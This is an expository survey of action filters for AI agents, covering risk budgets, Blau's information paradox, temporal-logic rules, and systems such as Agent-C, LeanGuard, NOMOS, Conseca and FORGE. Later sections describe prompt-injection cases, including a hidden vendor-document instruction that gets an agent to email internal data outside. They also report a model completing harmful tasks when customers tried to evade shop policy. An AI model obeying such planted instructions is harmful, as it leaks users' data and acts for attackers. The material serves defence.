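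Rockafellar and Uryasev note in *Conditional VaR for General Loss Distributions* that the two measures lead to the same portfolio when losses follow a normal distribution. The choice between them matters when losses are lopsided, with long periods of no loss followed by a disastrous one, as is usual for security constraints.

One disadvantage of conditional value at risk is that, unlike a plain limit, it requires somebody to say how bad the catastrophe is, and the answer can depend on events too rare to measure. Suppose some of the quick method's failures would corrupt the records and make them unavailable for 1,000 hours. If the probability of that is 1 in 1,000 and the total probability of failure is still 0.04, the measure rises from 1.6 to 21.6 hours and the method fails the 10-hour limit. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the measure is 3.6 hours and the method passes.

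### Many small risks

An agent may recommend thousands of actions a year, and a filter that checks them one at a time can let through a great deal of risk. Take 100 independent actions, each with a 0.009 probability of harm. Every one passes a limit of 0.01, yet

$$1-(1-0.009)^{100}\approx 0.60$$

is the probability of at least one harm. Lowering the limit only postpones the problem, since a longer series brings the total back up.

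This difficulty is familiar in philosophy from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006), which raises it against moral theories with absolute prohibitions. In the paper's example, as Tarsney presents it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and someone with a rifle can stop them only by shooting them. Shooting a would-be murderer is right and shooting an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, but nobody knows whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Suppose the theory permits an act if its probability of killing an innocent person is at most 0.10, and each skier has a 0.09 probability of being innocent. Each shot is then acceptable, but shooting both skiers carries a probability of 0.17 and is forbidden. If a marksman could hit both with one bullet, that single shot would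 be forbidden while two separate shots would each be acceptable, so the verdict seems to depend on how many bullets are used.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows why dropping the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Prohibiting any positive probability of a violation forbids practically every action, while a prohibition that covers only certain violations almost never applies. Courts face the same choice. They would convict nobody if they required certainty of guilt, but with any lower standard, a system that tries enough people is practically sure to punish some who are innocent.

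In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach argues that the same problem affects any rule that judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, if the rule allows some risks and forbids others. Such a rule must forbid some combination of outcomes and probabilities. Enough permitted acts can add up to that combination, so the rule will permit each act but forbid an equivalent whole. By this argument, a limit on the conditional value at risk of single actions has the same defect as a limit on probability.

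Tarsney, in one of several available replies, judges each choice separately and derives the verdict on a series from the verdicts on its parts. On this view, the marksman with one bullet is making two choices, because the marksman could shoot either skier alone. But if the only options are to shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, with a probability of 0.17, and shooting both becomes forbidden. Tarsney admits this is a very odd result.

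Lee-Stronach prefers to compare the available acts. One version of this approach minimises wrongdoing first and considers benefits only to break ties. As a filter, this would be extreme, because the agent would have to recommend the action with the lowest probability of harm, however little it achieved. Another version limits how much benefits can count against a wrong, so that no amount of benefit justifies a violation that is certain to occur, but a modest amount can justify a small risk of one. This version is more usable, but it needs a justification for why helping a thousandth person should count for less than helping the first.

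Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, takes up an idea from Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), to ignore risks that are small enough. If a death were simply treated as infinitely bad, a doctor choosing between drugs with a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 probability of killing the patient would find all three equally and infinitely bad. But ignoring small risks again allows them to add up to a large one, and Smith proposes to decide which risks are negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable. This may suit moral judgement, but a hospital with a 60 per cent chance of losing its records has a problem whether or not each failure would be abnormal.

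For a filter, the natural answer is a risk budget, a limit on the probability of harm over a whole series of actions. Its formal basis goes back to *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, which restricts the joint probability of several events. If action $t$ has probability $p_t$ of harm and the budget is $B$, it is enough to require

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t\le B$$

because the probability of at least one harm can never exceed the sum. This holds whether or not the harms are independent. The filter deducts $p_t$ whenever it accepts an action and stops accepting risky ones when the account is empty.

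With a budget of 0.10, only 11 of the 100 actions fit, which may be far too strict. If a single hidden fault would cause all the harms, they happen together or not at all, and the probability of any harm over the 100 actions is 0.009. If no two harms can happen together, it is 0.90. The sum of the individual probabilities is 0.90 in both cases, so a filter without information about how failures are linked has to assume the worst case. However, the sum is also the expected number of harmful actions, which an institution may want to limit even when failures happen together.

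An agent that spends its risk budget as requests arrive can use it up on trivial restarts in January and have nothing left for an attack in March. To avoid this, it can keep a reserve, or set a minimum gain in score per unit of risk, $\lambda$, and accept an action only when its gain exceeds $\lambda p_t$. The second method trades risk against score within the period, and only the total is a hard limit. An action that turns out to be harmless must not restore the risk budget it used, since otherwise an agent that had been lucky so far could take all 100 actions. A budget of 0.01 that resets every week allows about a 41 per cent chance of harm over a year if the weeks are independent.

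Tarsney thinks a lifetime budget for moral risk is implausible, because one person could be allowed to take a risk that another may not, simply for having taken fewer risks before. This objection seems much weaker for a hospital's software, where the point is to control the number of outages and no agent has a complaint about its allowance. Patients might have a complaint, though, because a patient who needs a risky action the day after the budget runs out is worse off than one who needed it the day before, for reasons unrelated to either of them.

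### When a test makes things look worse

Free information should never hurt, since one can always ignore it. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found that a chance constraint can overturn this. In Blau's example

$$0>\mathrm{EVSI}>\mathrm{EVPI}$$

where EVSI is the expected value of sample information, meaning the average gain from seeing some imperfect evidence before choosing, and EVPI is the expected value of learning the truth. Both were negative, and perfect knowledge was worse than a sample.

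The hospital example shows how this happens. Give isolation a score of 0.80 and a single figure of 0.10 for the probability of an outage, so that it just passes the limit. The fallback is to reset the credentials, with a score of 0.65 and a probability of 0.02. A free test of the network would show that the probability for isolation is really 0.02 or really 0.18, with equal chances, and would leave the scores and the fallback's probability unchanged. If the test shows 0.18, the filter rejects isolation and the technician has to reset the credentials. The average score with the test is

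$$0.5(0.80)+0.5(0.65)=0.725$$

so an agent that cares only about its score would give up as much as 0.075 to avoid the test. Meanwhile the probability of an outage falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Patients may well be better off, and the test looks harmful only because the score leaves the outage out.

Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, explain what has gone wrong. In terms of scores, let $b(x)$ be the probability of state $x$ and $v(x,a)$ the score of action $a$ in that state. Without a filter, the best available score is

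$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_x b(x)\,v(x,a)$$

This is the maximum of several linear functions of $b$, so it is convex in $b$. The beliefs that a test may produce average out to the belief held before the test, so the average of a convex function over them is at least as high as its value at the earlier belief. A free test therefore cannot lower the expected score.

A filter based on probability breaks the convexity and causes the paradox, because it makes the permitted actions depend on what the agent believes. As the probability of harm rises past 0.10, the best permitted score drops suddenly from 0.80 to 0.65. A rule that forbids an action in a given state of the world has no such effect, because it is equivalent to an infinite loss in that state.

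The same drop can make a nearly useless test look valuable. Suppose isolation has a 0.101 probability of causing an outage, just over the limit, and a test would move this to 0.099 or 0.103 with equal chances. Without the test, the score is 0.65. With it, isolation falls under the limit half the time and the average score rises to 0.725. The technician learns almost nothing from the test, but the probability of an outage rises from 0.02 to about 0.06. An agent that chooses tests by their effect on its score would avoid testing when the probability is just under the limit and keep testing when it is just over.

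People have the same incentive to avoid information. Pozzi and colleagues model a manager who must repair a structure whenever its probability of failure exceeds a regulator's threshold, although the manager would prefer to wait. In their worked example, a manager whose structure is below the threshold would pay up to 14 per cent of the repair cost to prevent an inspection. They also cite an environmental clean-up in which few field samples were taken, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that had predicted success.

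Blau's paper started a long argument. Charnes and Cooper replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They separated the ordering of the two values from the fact that both were negative, and complained that Blau had only sketched the wider objections. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* was much harsher. It compared chance constraints with recourse models, which include the later corrective action and its cost, and judged chance constraints seriously deficient for modelling decisions. After a further exchange between Jagannathan and LaValle, Nau used a numerical example in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)* to show that the value of information was still hard to explain within chance-constrained programming.

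One fix is to subtract expected harm from the score instead of capping the probability of harm. Pozzi and colleagues point out that if the manager's losses are proportional to society's, the threshold becomes redundant and information regains its ordinary value. For the hospital, the first test lowers the score by 0.075 and the probability of an outage by 0.08, so it is worth doing if the harm from an outage is more than about 0.94 on the same scale. But this requires putting a number on that harm, and it replaces the hard constraint with a penalty.

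The other repair keeps the limit but applies it to the whole plan, before anyone sees the test result. A plan specifies an action for each possible result. To make the test useful, suppose the test also shows that wiping the server, which scores 0.85, has a probability of 0.02 in the good case and 0.28 in the bad case.

| Plan | Average score | Probability of an outage, before the test | Passes if the limit applies after the test? | Passes if the limit applies to the plan? |
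|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then isolate only in the good case and otherwise reset credentials | 0.725 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Test, then isolate whatever it shows | 0.80 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| Test, then wipe in the good case and isolate in the bad one | 0.825 | 0.10 | No | Yes |

Isolating regardless of the test result has the same score and total risk as isolating without a test. Every earlier plan is therefore still available, so the test cannot lower the best score. Here it raises the best score to 0.825, because the technician can reserve the risk for the case where it is hard to avoid. This is again a risk budget, with each branch's risk weighted by its probability. It is also close to the original idea, since Charnes and Cooper were already looking for rules for how to act at each stage of a sequence in their 1959 paper.

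Applying the limit to the whole plan before the test does not limit the risk once the result is known. If the result is bad, the technician knows that isolation has a 0.18 probability of cutting off the wards, nearly twice the hospital's limit, but the filter still allows it because the result might have been better. That would be hard to defend to the patients. It may also be hard to defend in court, since Pozzi and colleagues note that the law usually treats knowingly exposing others to a risk as worse than failing to take care. The technician will also be tempted to apply the limit again after the test, which would bring back the paradox. And a filter that receives one action at a time cannot apply the limit unless it is also given the plan.

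The objection is stronger when the test is perfect. Suppose a test reveals whether isolation will cause an outage, and the probability that it will is 0.10. The plan to isolate regardless of the result still passes, even though in one case out of ten it causes an outage that the test predicted. A second, looser limit on each case would prevent this. If the limit is 0.20 after the test and 0.10 for the plan, isolation with a 0.18 probability of an outage passes, but isolation that is certain to cause one doesn't. The second limit brings back some of the incentive to avoid tests, but only tests that could raise the probability above 0.20.

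## Rules about permissions, obligations and the order of actions

The hospital can forbid anyone to wipe a server that has no up-to-date backup, instead of estimating how likely a wipe is to destroy patient records. Such a rule usually reflects a judgement of risk that somebody made in advance for every case. The rule will therefore stop a harmless wipe of an empty test server and permit a wipe that relies on a backup nobody has tried to restore.

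### Permissions by role

The simplest rules specify who may do what. HealthAgents was a planned system for diagnosing brain tumours, in which clinicians would share patient data and classifiers among about sixty centres. *Developing a Security Protocol for a Distributed Decision Support System*, by Xiao, Lewis and Gibb, sorts the system's operations into eight levels of sensitivity. At level 0, often only the patient's principal physician may update a private record. At level 3, only an experienced clinician may create a classifier. Every hospital in the network may run a global classifier (level 6), and even hospitals outside it may consult the directory of resources (level 7).

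A permission can depend on the individual (levels 0, 1 and 4), the role (level 3) or the organisation (the other four levels). One request can also need several permissions. To run a local classifier on a local case, a clinician needs permission to read the case and separate permission to run the classifier. If the case is at a second hospital and the classifier at a third, each of those hospitals applies its own policy to the identity that the clinician's home hospital has confirmed.

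When a hospital's policy conflicts with the network's, the hospital's policy takes precedence. This fits the hospital's responsibility for its own patients, but it lets a hospital be laxer than the network as well as stricter.

Level 4 covers the reputation scores of classifiers, which influence later diagnoses. Inexperienced users might give unreasonable scores, so only an experienced clinician who has run the classifier on a case and knows the correct diagnosis may change its score. This condition depends on what the clinician has already done, so a list of roles cannot express it.

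### Permission, prohibition and obligation

A norm lays down what somebody may do, must do or must not do. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies norms, writes $O\,a$ for "$a$ is obligatory" and defines the other two notions from it:

$$\text{forbidden: }F\,a=O\,\neg a,\qquad \text{permitted: }P\,a=\neg O\,\neg a$$

An action is forbidden when there is an obligation to refrain from it, and permitted otherwise. Many security systems use a stricter definition and block every action that lacks explicit permission. The two definitions differ on actions that whoever wrote the rules did not foresee, such as calls to a newly installed tool.

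Prohibitions remove acts from the list of candidates, and the agent recommends the best of those that remain. An obligation can remove more, because it rules out every candidate incompatible with it. If policy requires staff to isolate a server in certain circumstances, isolation is then the only response left and the scores no longer matter. Some moral theories hold that the best available act is always the only permitted one. On that view, the filter would be redundant, because the ranking would already determine what is allowed.

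Norms can also conflict. Suppose the hospital requires staff to take offline any server with a confirmed intruder, but forbids them to take a server offline without the consent of the wards that use it. If the wards refuse, isolating or wiping the server breaks the second rule, while resetting the credentials or keeping watch breaks the first. A filter that applies both rules rejects every action, so the agent has nothing to recommend.

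One way to resolve conflicts between rules is to rank them. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) begins with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, in which each law gives way to the ones before it, and with a story in which the ranking fails. A robot has orders to fetch selenium from a dangerous deposit. Inadequate instructions weaken the law of obedience, and the robot's high price strengthens the law of self-protection, so the two laws balance and the robot circles the deposit endlessly. Another method, which lawyers use, is to let a specific rule override a general one.

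Neufeld's own design removes noncompliant actions and, if no action complies, offers a "lesser evil". Someone still has to define which evil is lesser. If the hospital's filter counted broken rules, all four responses would tie at one each, and the agent would recommend the wipe on score alone. If the hospital instead ranked the wards' consent above the duty to disconnect, the agent would recommend the credential reset.

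### Rules about the past

Temporal logic is a notation for rules that depend on the order of events. It treats the history as a list, and a statement can be true at one event in the list and false at the next. Three operators look backwards from the current event:

- PREVIOUS $\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ was true at the event immediately before.
- ONCE $\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true now or was true at any earlier event.
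- $\varphi$ SINCE $\psi$ is true if $\psi$ was true at some event and $\varphi$ has been true at every event after that one, up to and including the current one.

The rule for the hospital's server is that nobody may wipe it unless a backup has succeeded since the last change to its data. With $\text{backup}(s)$ for the event that a backup of server $s$ succeeds, the rule is

$$\text{wipe}(s)\rightarrow\text{PREVIOUS}\big(\neg\text{change}(s)\ \text{SINCE}\ \text{backup}(s)\big)$$

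PREVIOUS is necessary because a wipe is itself a change. Without it, the bracketed part would have to be true at the wipe, where $\text{change}(s)$ is also true, so the filter would reject every wipe.

The filter does not have to reread the whole history each time. It can store one true-or-false value per server, $b$, and update it after each event $i$:

$$b_i=\text{backup}_i\vee(\neg\text{change}_i\wedge b_{i-1}),\qquad b_0=\text{false}$$

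A successful backup sets the value to true, a change sets it to false, and any other event does not affect it. The table compares this with a weaker rule, $\text{wipe}(s)\rightarrow\text{ONCE backup}(s)$, which only requires that a backup has succeeded at some time.

| Event | Stored value afterwards | Could a wipe come next? | Could it under the weaker rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A backup succeeds | True | Yes | Yes |
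| 2. A nurse saves a record | False | No | Yes |
| 3. A backup fails | False | No | Yes |
| 4. A backup succeeds | True | Yes | Yes |

After event 2, the weaker rule would allow a wipe that destroys the nurse's record.

The stronger rule still contains a mistake. Suppose a backup copies the data, a nurse saves a record, and only then does the backup report success. The last event is a successful backup with no change after it, so the filter allows the wipe and the record is lost. To prevent this, the condition must also rule out changes while the backup is running:

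$$\neg\text{change}(s)\ \text{SINCE}\ \big(\text{backup}(s)\wedge(\neg\text{change}(s)\ \text{SINCE}\ \text{start}(s))\big)$$

This works if backups of the same server never overlap. On a busy server, though, data may change constantly, and the corrected rule will then not permit a wipe until the technician has stopped the changes, for example by isolating the server. The rule also does nothing about an intruder's changes, which a fresh backup will preserve.

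### How Agent-C checks a call

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, applies rules about order to tool calls, the structured requests with which a language model gets other software to act. Its most useful form of rule is Before. Whenever the agent calls tool $P$ under condition $\varphi_1$, it must already have called tool $Q$ in a way that meets condition $\varphi_2$:

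$$\forall t\,\big[(\text{call}_t=P\wedge\varphi_1)\rightarrow\exists t'<t\,(\text{call}_{t'}=Q\wedge\varphi_2)\big]$$

In an online shop, for instance, the agent may look up an order only after it has found the customer by email address. The order must also exist and belong to that customer.

Agent-C keeps a trace of every tool call so far, with its inputs, its output and relevant facts about the state of the tools. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C first runs any queries needed to check the rules, such as whether a refund would go to the original payment method. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. A program called Z3 then searches for a continuation of the trace that would satisfy all the rules, and the call goes ahead if one exists.

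If none exists, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models it can go back to the point where the model began to write the tool's name, but with models that run on a company's servers it has to resend the whole prompt. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message with possible reasons before the next attempt.

Agent-C searches for a continuation because some rules concern future actions. If the agent must close every file it opens, opening one does not yet break the rule, so Agent-C allows it. If the agent finishes with the file still open, Agent-C can only register an error, because blocking calls cannot force the agent to close it.

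For the hospital, a Before rule that required an earlier backup would be the weak version from the table. One can get closer to the real rule with a query. Suppose that the backup tool returns an identifier for the version of the data it copied and that the server can report its current version. The rule can then be

$$\text{Before}\big(\text{wipe}(s),\ \text{True},\ k{:}\,\text{backup}(s'),\ s=s'\wedge\text{output}(k)=\text{state}(\text{version}(s))\big)$$

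Comparing versions catches changes that counting events in the trace would miss. The trace contains only the agent's own calls, so it would not include a record saved by a nurse, but that save would change the version. The comparison also catches a change made while the backup was running.

Kamath and colleagues' method does not catch a change made between the check and the wipe, because it assumes that no other process alters the state of the tools. That assumption is false on a hospital server. The technician would have to isolate the server, back it up and then wipe it.

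Writing that order as two Before rules introduces a new error. One rule would require a backup before a wipe, and the other would require isolation before a backup. The second rule applies to every backup, so it would block the routine nightly backup of any server in use. Kamath and colleagues warn that chains of Before rules are more restrictive than the order the rule writer intended.

In tests in a simulated shop and a simulated airline, agents using Agent-C complied with the policy in every run. The design guarantees this if the rules are correct. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, completed the harmful task in 5 of the 17 shop scenarios in which a customer tried to get round the policy.

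### LeanGuard and what its proof covers

This type of filter can fail because of errors in its own code. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) address this by writing both the rules and the program that evaluates them in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

The model proposes an ordinary tool call and never writes Lean. LeanGuard intercepts the call, and an adapter reads the current state of the database and derives the facts the policy needs. LeanGuard also keeps a journal of earlier events, with the facts it recorded when each action was sent. It does not accept the model's assertions or text in a tool's output as evidence, so a note saying that the customer has already approved the purchase has no effect.

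LeanGuard then evaluates rules of three types on the context $c$, which consists of the proposed call, the current facts and the journal. A permit authorises a class of actions, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks an action outright:

$$\text{allow}\iff\bigvee_{p}p(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{r}r(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{f}\neg f(c)\ \wedge\ \text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

LeanGuard allows an action only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and the evaluation runs without errors. The last condition matters when a rule contains "not". Suppose staff may wipe a server only if it is not under legal hold, and the record of legal holds is missing. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and denies the wipe, whereas a program that treated it as "no hold" would allow the wipe.

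The three temporal operators are built in, and an author can restrict each to a time window or to events that concern the same resource, so that a backup of one server does not count for another. If the journal also records changes made by ward staff, the requirement fails for the hospital's history after event 3. LeanGuard starts from the newest event and first finds a failed backup, which is neither a change nor a success. It then reaches the nurse's record, which is a change, before it has found a successful backup.

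The agent gets back the identifier of the failed rule, the supporting evidence and a hint in plain language, such as to back up the server first. If the agent backs up the server successfully and proposes the wipe again, LeanGuard allows it. LeanGuard records the wipe in the journal before the tool runs, so a rule allowing only one wipe holds even while the outcome is unknown.

The proof covers the step from rules and evidence to a decision. Sankar and colleagues define the rule language separately in an existing Lean library for temporal logic. They reverse the history so that the newest event comes first, which turns SINCE into the better-known operator "until". They prove that, for every history, the program reports a rule as satisfied exactly when it is satisfied under that definition, and they extend the proof to the whole decision. Lean checks the proof once, when the policy is built,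 and a script rejects any theorem that relies on a placeholder instead of a proof.

People still have to ensure several things that the theorem does not prove. The adapter has to report the database correctly, every call that matters has to pass through LeanGuard, and something outside the proof has to turn a customer's free-form reply into a record of consent. Most importantly, someone has to write the right rules. The first version of the backup rule, which overlooks changes made while a backup is running, would get the same proof as the corrected version.

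A language model drafted the 45 rules for the benchmark policies, and people corrected them by hand. Two of the finished rules are still stricter than the written policy, and they accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean-based system that offers partial help. Rule writers can state a general property, such as no network access after reading a sensitive file, and prove that their rules guarantee it. They can still choose the wrong property, but one sentence is easier to get right than a long list of rules.

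### From written policy to formal rules

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary prose. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured what goes wrong when a language model turns these policies into rules that software enforces literally. Their compiler splits a policy into clauses. For each clause, the model picks a condition from a fixed list and names the tools it applies to. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that a majority of the runs produce.

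A rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a tool while a condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks it until a condition holds. If nobody knows whether the backup is up to date, the prohibition "no wipe while the backup is out of date" allows the wipe, but the precondition "no wipe until the backup is up to date" blocks it. The compiler therefore uses preconditions where possible for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

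Before the vote, the compiler checks each candidate rule against the list of tools, without using a language model. In total, 29 of the 79 candidates for an airline's policy and 7 of the 53 for a shop's policy had a structural defect, meaning that they named real tools but could not work as intended. For example, the shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the only two that can authenticate a customer, so no conversation could have proceeded.

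Ten airline rules and 5 shop rules remained after repairs, rejections, merging of duplicates and voting. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never function. These tests used a fairly small model, with 26 billion parameters, but a leading commercial model made two of the same types of mistake.

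The check for such deadlocks examines one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that block each other. If a hospital had one rule requiring a backup before isolation and another requiring isolation before a backup, staff could do neither.

A rule can also be enforced exactly as written but misstate the policy. One telecoms clause required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced the opposite, a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, and this passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules on old conversations in which an unfiltered agent had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. This kind of replay can reveal excessive refusals, but not a rule that is too weak or a clause that the compiler left out.

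| Written policy | What the compiler produced | Effect | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the customer first | A block on every tool, including authentication | Nothing could happen | Structural check |
| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment | A ban on requesting payment for overdue bills | Would have refused nearly all proper requests | Replay of old conversations |
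| Basic economy flights cannot be modified | A block on the tool that changes flights and cabins | Refused cabin upgrades that the policy allows | Later review of individual refusals |
| Create only the calendar events the user requested | A check that the user had requested some change | Created an event planted by an attacker | A successful attack |
| Refund to the original payment method or a gift card | No rule | Allowed refunds to the wrong card | Audit of the measurements |

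The rules that Yu and colleagues evaluated still contained the last three errors. The calendar error seems to have been partly due to chance, because another run of the compiler on the same policy produced a rule that would have stopped the planted event.

To measure overall accuracy, they compared the agents' actions with a separate set of handwritten rules. The filter cut the share of the airline agent's state-changing calls that broke one of those rules from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent. In the shop, the share fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. The agents also completed about as many tasks with the compiled rules as with the handwritten ones. For the airline agent, the shares were 47.6 and 42.8 per cent respectively.

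These figures depend on the handwritten set, which was itself faulty. It contained the same mistake about cabin upgrades, so it would also have blocked all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules would have blocked, including those that should have been allowed. It also lacked the clause on refunds and another on exchanges. When Yu and colleagues added those two, the share of violations that got past the shop's filter rose from 3.3 to 6.9 per cent. The compiler had produced no candidates for 2 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 4 of the 12 sections of the shop policy.

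Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the policies. Both require the customer's confirmation before certain changes, but if an agent lists three changes and the customer answers "yes" once, it is unclear whether that covers all three. The unfiltered airline agent broke the rules in 66.3 per cent of its state-changing calls if each change needs its own confirmation, and in 36.8 per cent if one answer covers the batch. Because the reading of this one clause changes the result by about thirty points, no translation can be accurate to within a few per cent.

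Kamath and colleagues report a better result from a smaller test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop policy into Agent-C's language. Under those rules, an agent complied in every run and completed 42.11 per cent of its tasks, the same results as under handwritten rules. The model's rules differed from the handwritten ones in that they tended to include unnecessary checks. The test used only one set of ordinary shop tasks, so it cannot show whether the two sets of rules would have different effects in situations those tasks did not cover.

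*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which writes a new policy for every task because the same action may be right for one task and wrong for another. For example, deleting an email may be right when the user wants to clear out rubbish and wrong when the user wants a summary. A language model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and information that the developer trusts, such as the user's list of addresses. It does not see the contents of emails, where an attacker could plant instructions. The model produces a list of permitted calls, with patterns that the arguments must match and a human-readable reason for each rule. Ordinary software then enforces the list.

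In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent emails from work. The resulting policy forbids deletion and allows emails only from Alice, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. This is a sensible guess, but it would block a reply to an urgent message if the subject line lacked that word. The policy is also loose in places, such as the sender pattern, which accepts any name containing "alice", including "malice".

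Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent on 20 office tasks, running each task five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that only banned deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned every change. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. They did not measure how often the policies Conseca generated matched what users wanted, so there is little evidence that those policies are accurate.

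A policy of this type cannot account for actions that depend on what the agent will read. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the model has to write the policy without access to that request. Conseca also checks each action alone, so it could allow or forbid the wipe but could not make it depend on an earlier backup.

### What temporal logic cannot express well

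Many norms concern what people must do after they have broken another norm. Suppose the hospital adds a second rule to the first: anyone who wipes a server without an up-to-date backup must tell the wards. With $b$ for "the backup is up to date", the two rules in temporal logic are

$$\text{ALWAYS}(\text{wipe}\rightarrow b),\qquad \text{ALWAYS}\big((\text{wipe}\wedge\neg b)\rightarrow\text{EVENTUALLY tell}\big)$$

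Any history that satisfies the first rule also satisfies the second, because it contains no wipe without a backup and so there is nothing to report. If a history breaks the first rule, it breaks the combined rule too, whether or not anybody tells the wards. The combined rule is therefore equivalent to the first rule alone, and the duty to tell the wards has no effect. A filter can check the rules separately and report which ones failed, as LeanGuard does, but it then needs another principle to rank a technician who tells the wards above one who doesn't.

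A permission has no effect as a temporal formula, because it rules out no history. If the hospital decides that staff may wipe test servers without a backup, somebody has to write that exception into the original rule. A LeanGuard permit would not help either, because it cannot override a requirement.

Conflicting rules can also prevent an agent from recording an intruder. Suppose one rule requires the agent to disconnect a server at some time after it records an intruder as confirmed, and another forbids it ever to disconnect that server. Once the agent had recorded the intruder, it could no longer satisfy both rules. Under its definition of compliance, Agent-C would therefore block the call that records the intruder, so the agent would obey every rule but never record the break-in.

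Neufeld argues that temporal logic is too limited for reasoning about norms. Some systems of norms do yield constraints that it can express, and the dissertation gives a method for deriving them. The dissertation's alternative is a defeasible deontic logic, in which a general rule applies until a stronger or more specific one defeats it. The hospital could then add the exception for test servers as a separate rule and leave the original alone. However, nobody can tell what a rule does by reading it in isolation, because any other rule might defeat it. The evidence so far comes from agents playing simple computer games. Neufeld found the approach effective but flawed in these tests, and best combined with training that penalises violations.

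## Rules about where information comes from and where it goes

Suppose the agent at the hospital proposes to send a server's logs to an outside address. The action is probably fine if the technician supplied the address and it belongs to a security firm that the hospital has hired. But if the agent found the address in a line that the intruder wrote into the logs, sending them would give the intruder more data. *ActGov* notes that a single parameter can be harmless when the user provides it and malicious when it comes from an untrusted email. A rule about roles or the order of tool calls would treat the two cases alike. The filter needs the action's provenance, the record of which inputs and earlier events influenced it, to tell them apart.

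In prompt injection, an intruder hides instructions in data that the agent reads. A language model receives its orders and its data as one stream of text and may act on either. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, gave a smart-home agent an owner's request to read guests' messages, combined with a guest's instruction to open the front door. The attack remained practical even against a model trained to resist such instructions. It resembles what security researchers call a confused deputy, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act for them.

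### Integrity and confidentiality

Rules about information flow protect two things. Integrity requires that untrusted input must not steer an action. Confidentiality requires that secrets must not reach anyone who isn't allowed to read them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, enforce both by attaching labels to data. The simplest labels are trusted or untrusted and public or secret. A finer label lists who may read a piece of data and who may have written it. When the agent combines $x$ and $y$, the result gets

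$$\text{readers}(xy)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y),\qquad \text{writers}(xy)=\text{writers}(x)\cup\text{writers}(y)$$

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not authorised to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may see what it writes. That leaves only Alex ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco}), so the agent cannot reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the intersection would include him and the agent could send the reply.

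The two protections work best together. Costa and colleagues note that a confidentiality rule alone limits what an injection can leak but doesn't stop the injection. An attacker could still get the agent to delete files or change a password.

### FORGE and the vendor's document

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that combines both kinds of label in one rule. FORGE treats the agent as a black box that might attempt anything. It records messages, tool calls and tool results as events. It classes an event as an action if the event has effects outside the system or matters for security, and checks each action before it takes effect.

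A relation called happens-before is meant to capture whether one event could have influenced another, which clock times do not. Event A happens before event B if the same program produced A and later B, if A is a message that B's producer received before producing B, or if A is a tool call and B is its result. A also happens before B if a chain of these links leads from A to B. If one agent reads a hostile file at 10:00 and a second agent proposes an action at 10:01 without having received anything from the first, neither event happens before the other in this sense.

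In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address, and the agent obeys it.

| Event | What happens | Tainted? | Carries a secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | A system message configures the agent | No | No |
| $v_1$ | The user asks for the summary | No | No |
| $v_2$ | The agent calls a tool to read the vendor's document | No | No |
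| $v_3$ | The file system returns the document | Yes | No |
| $v_4$ | The agent calls the tool to read a sensitive internal file | Yes | No |
| $v_5$ | The file system returns that file | Yes | Yes |
| $v_6$ | The agent tries to email an outside recipient | Yes | Yes |

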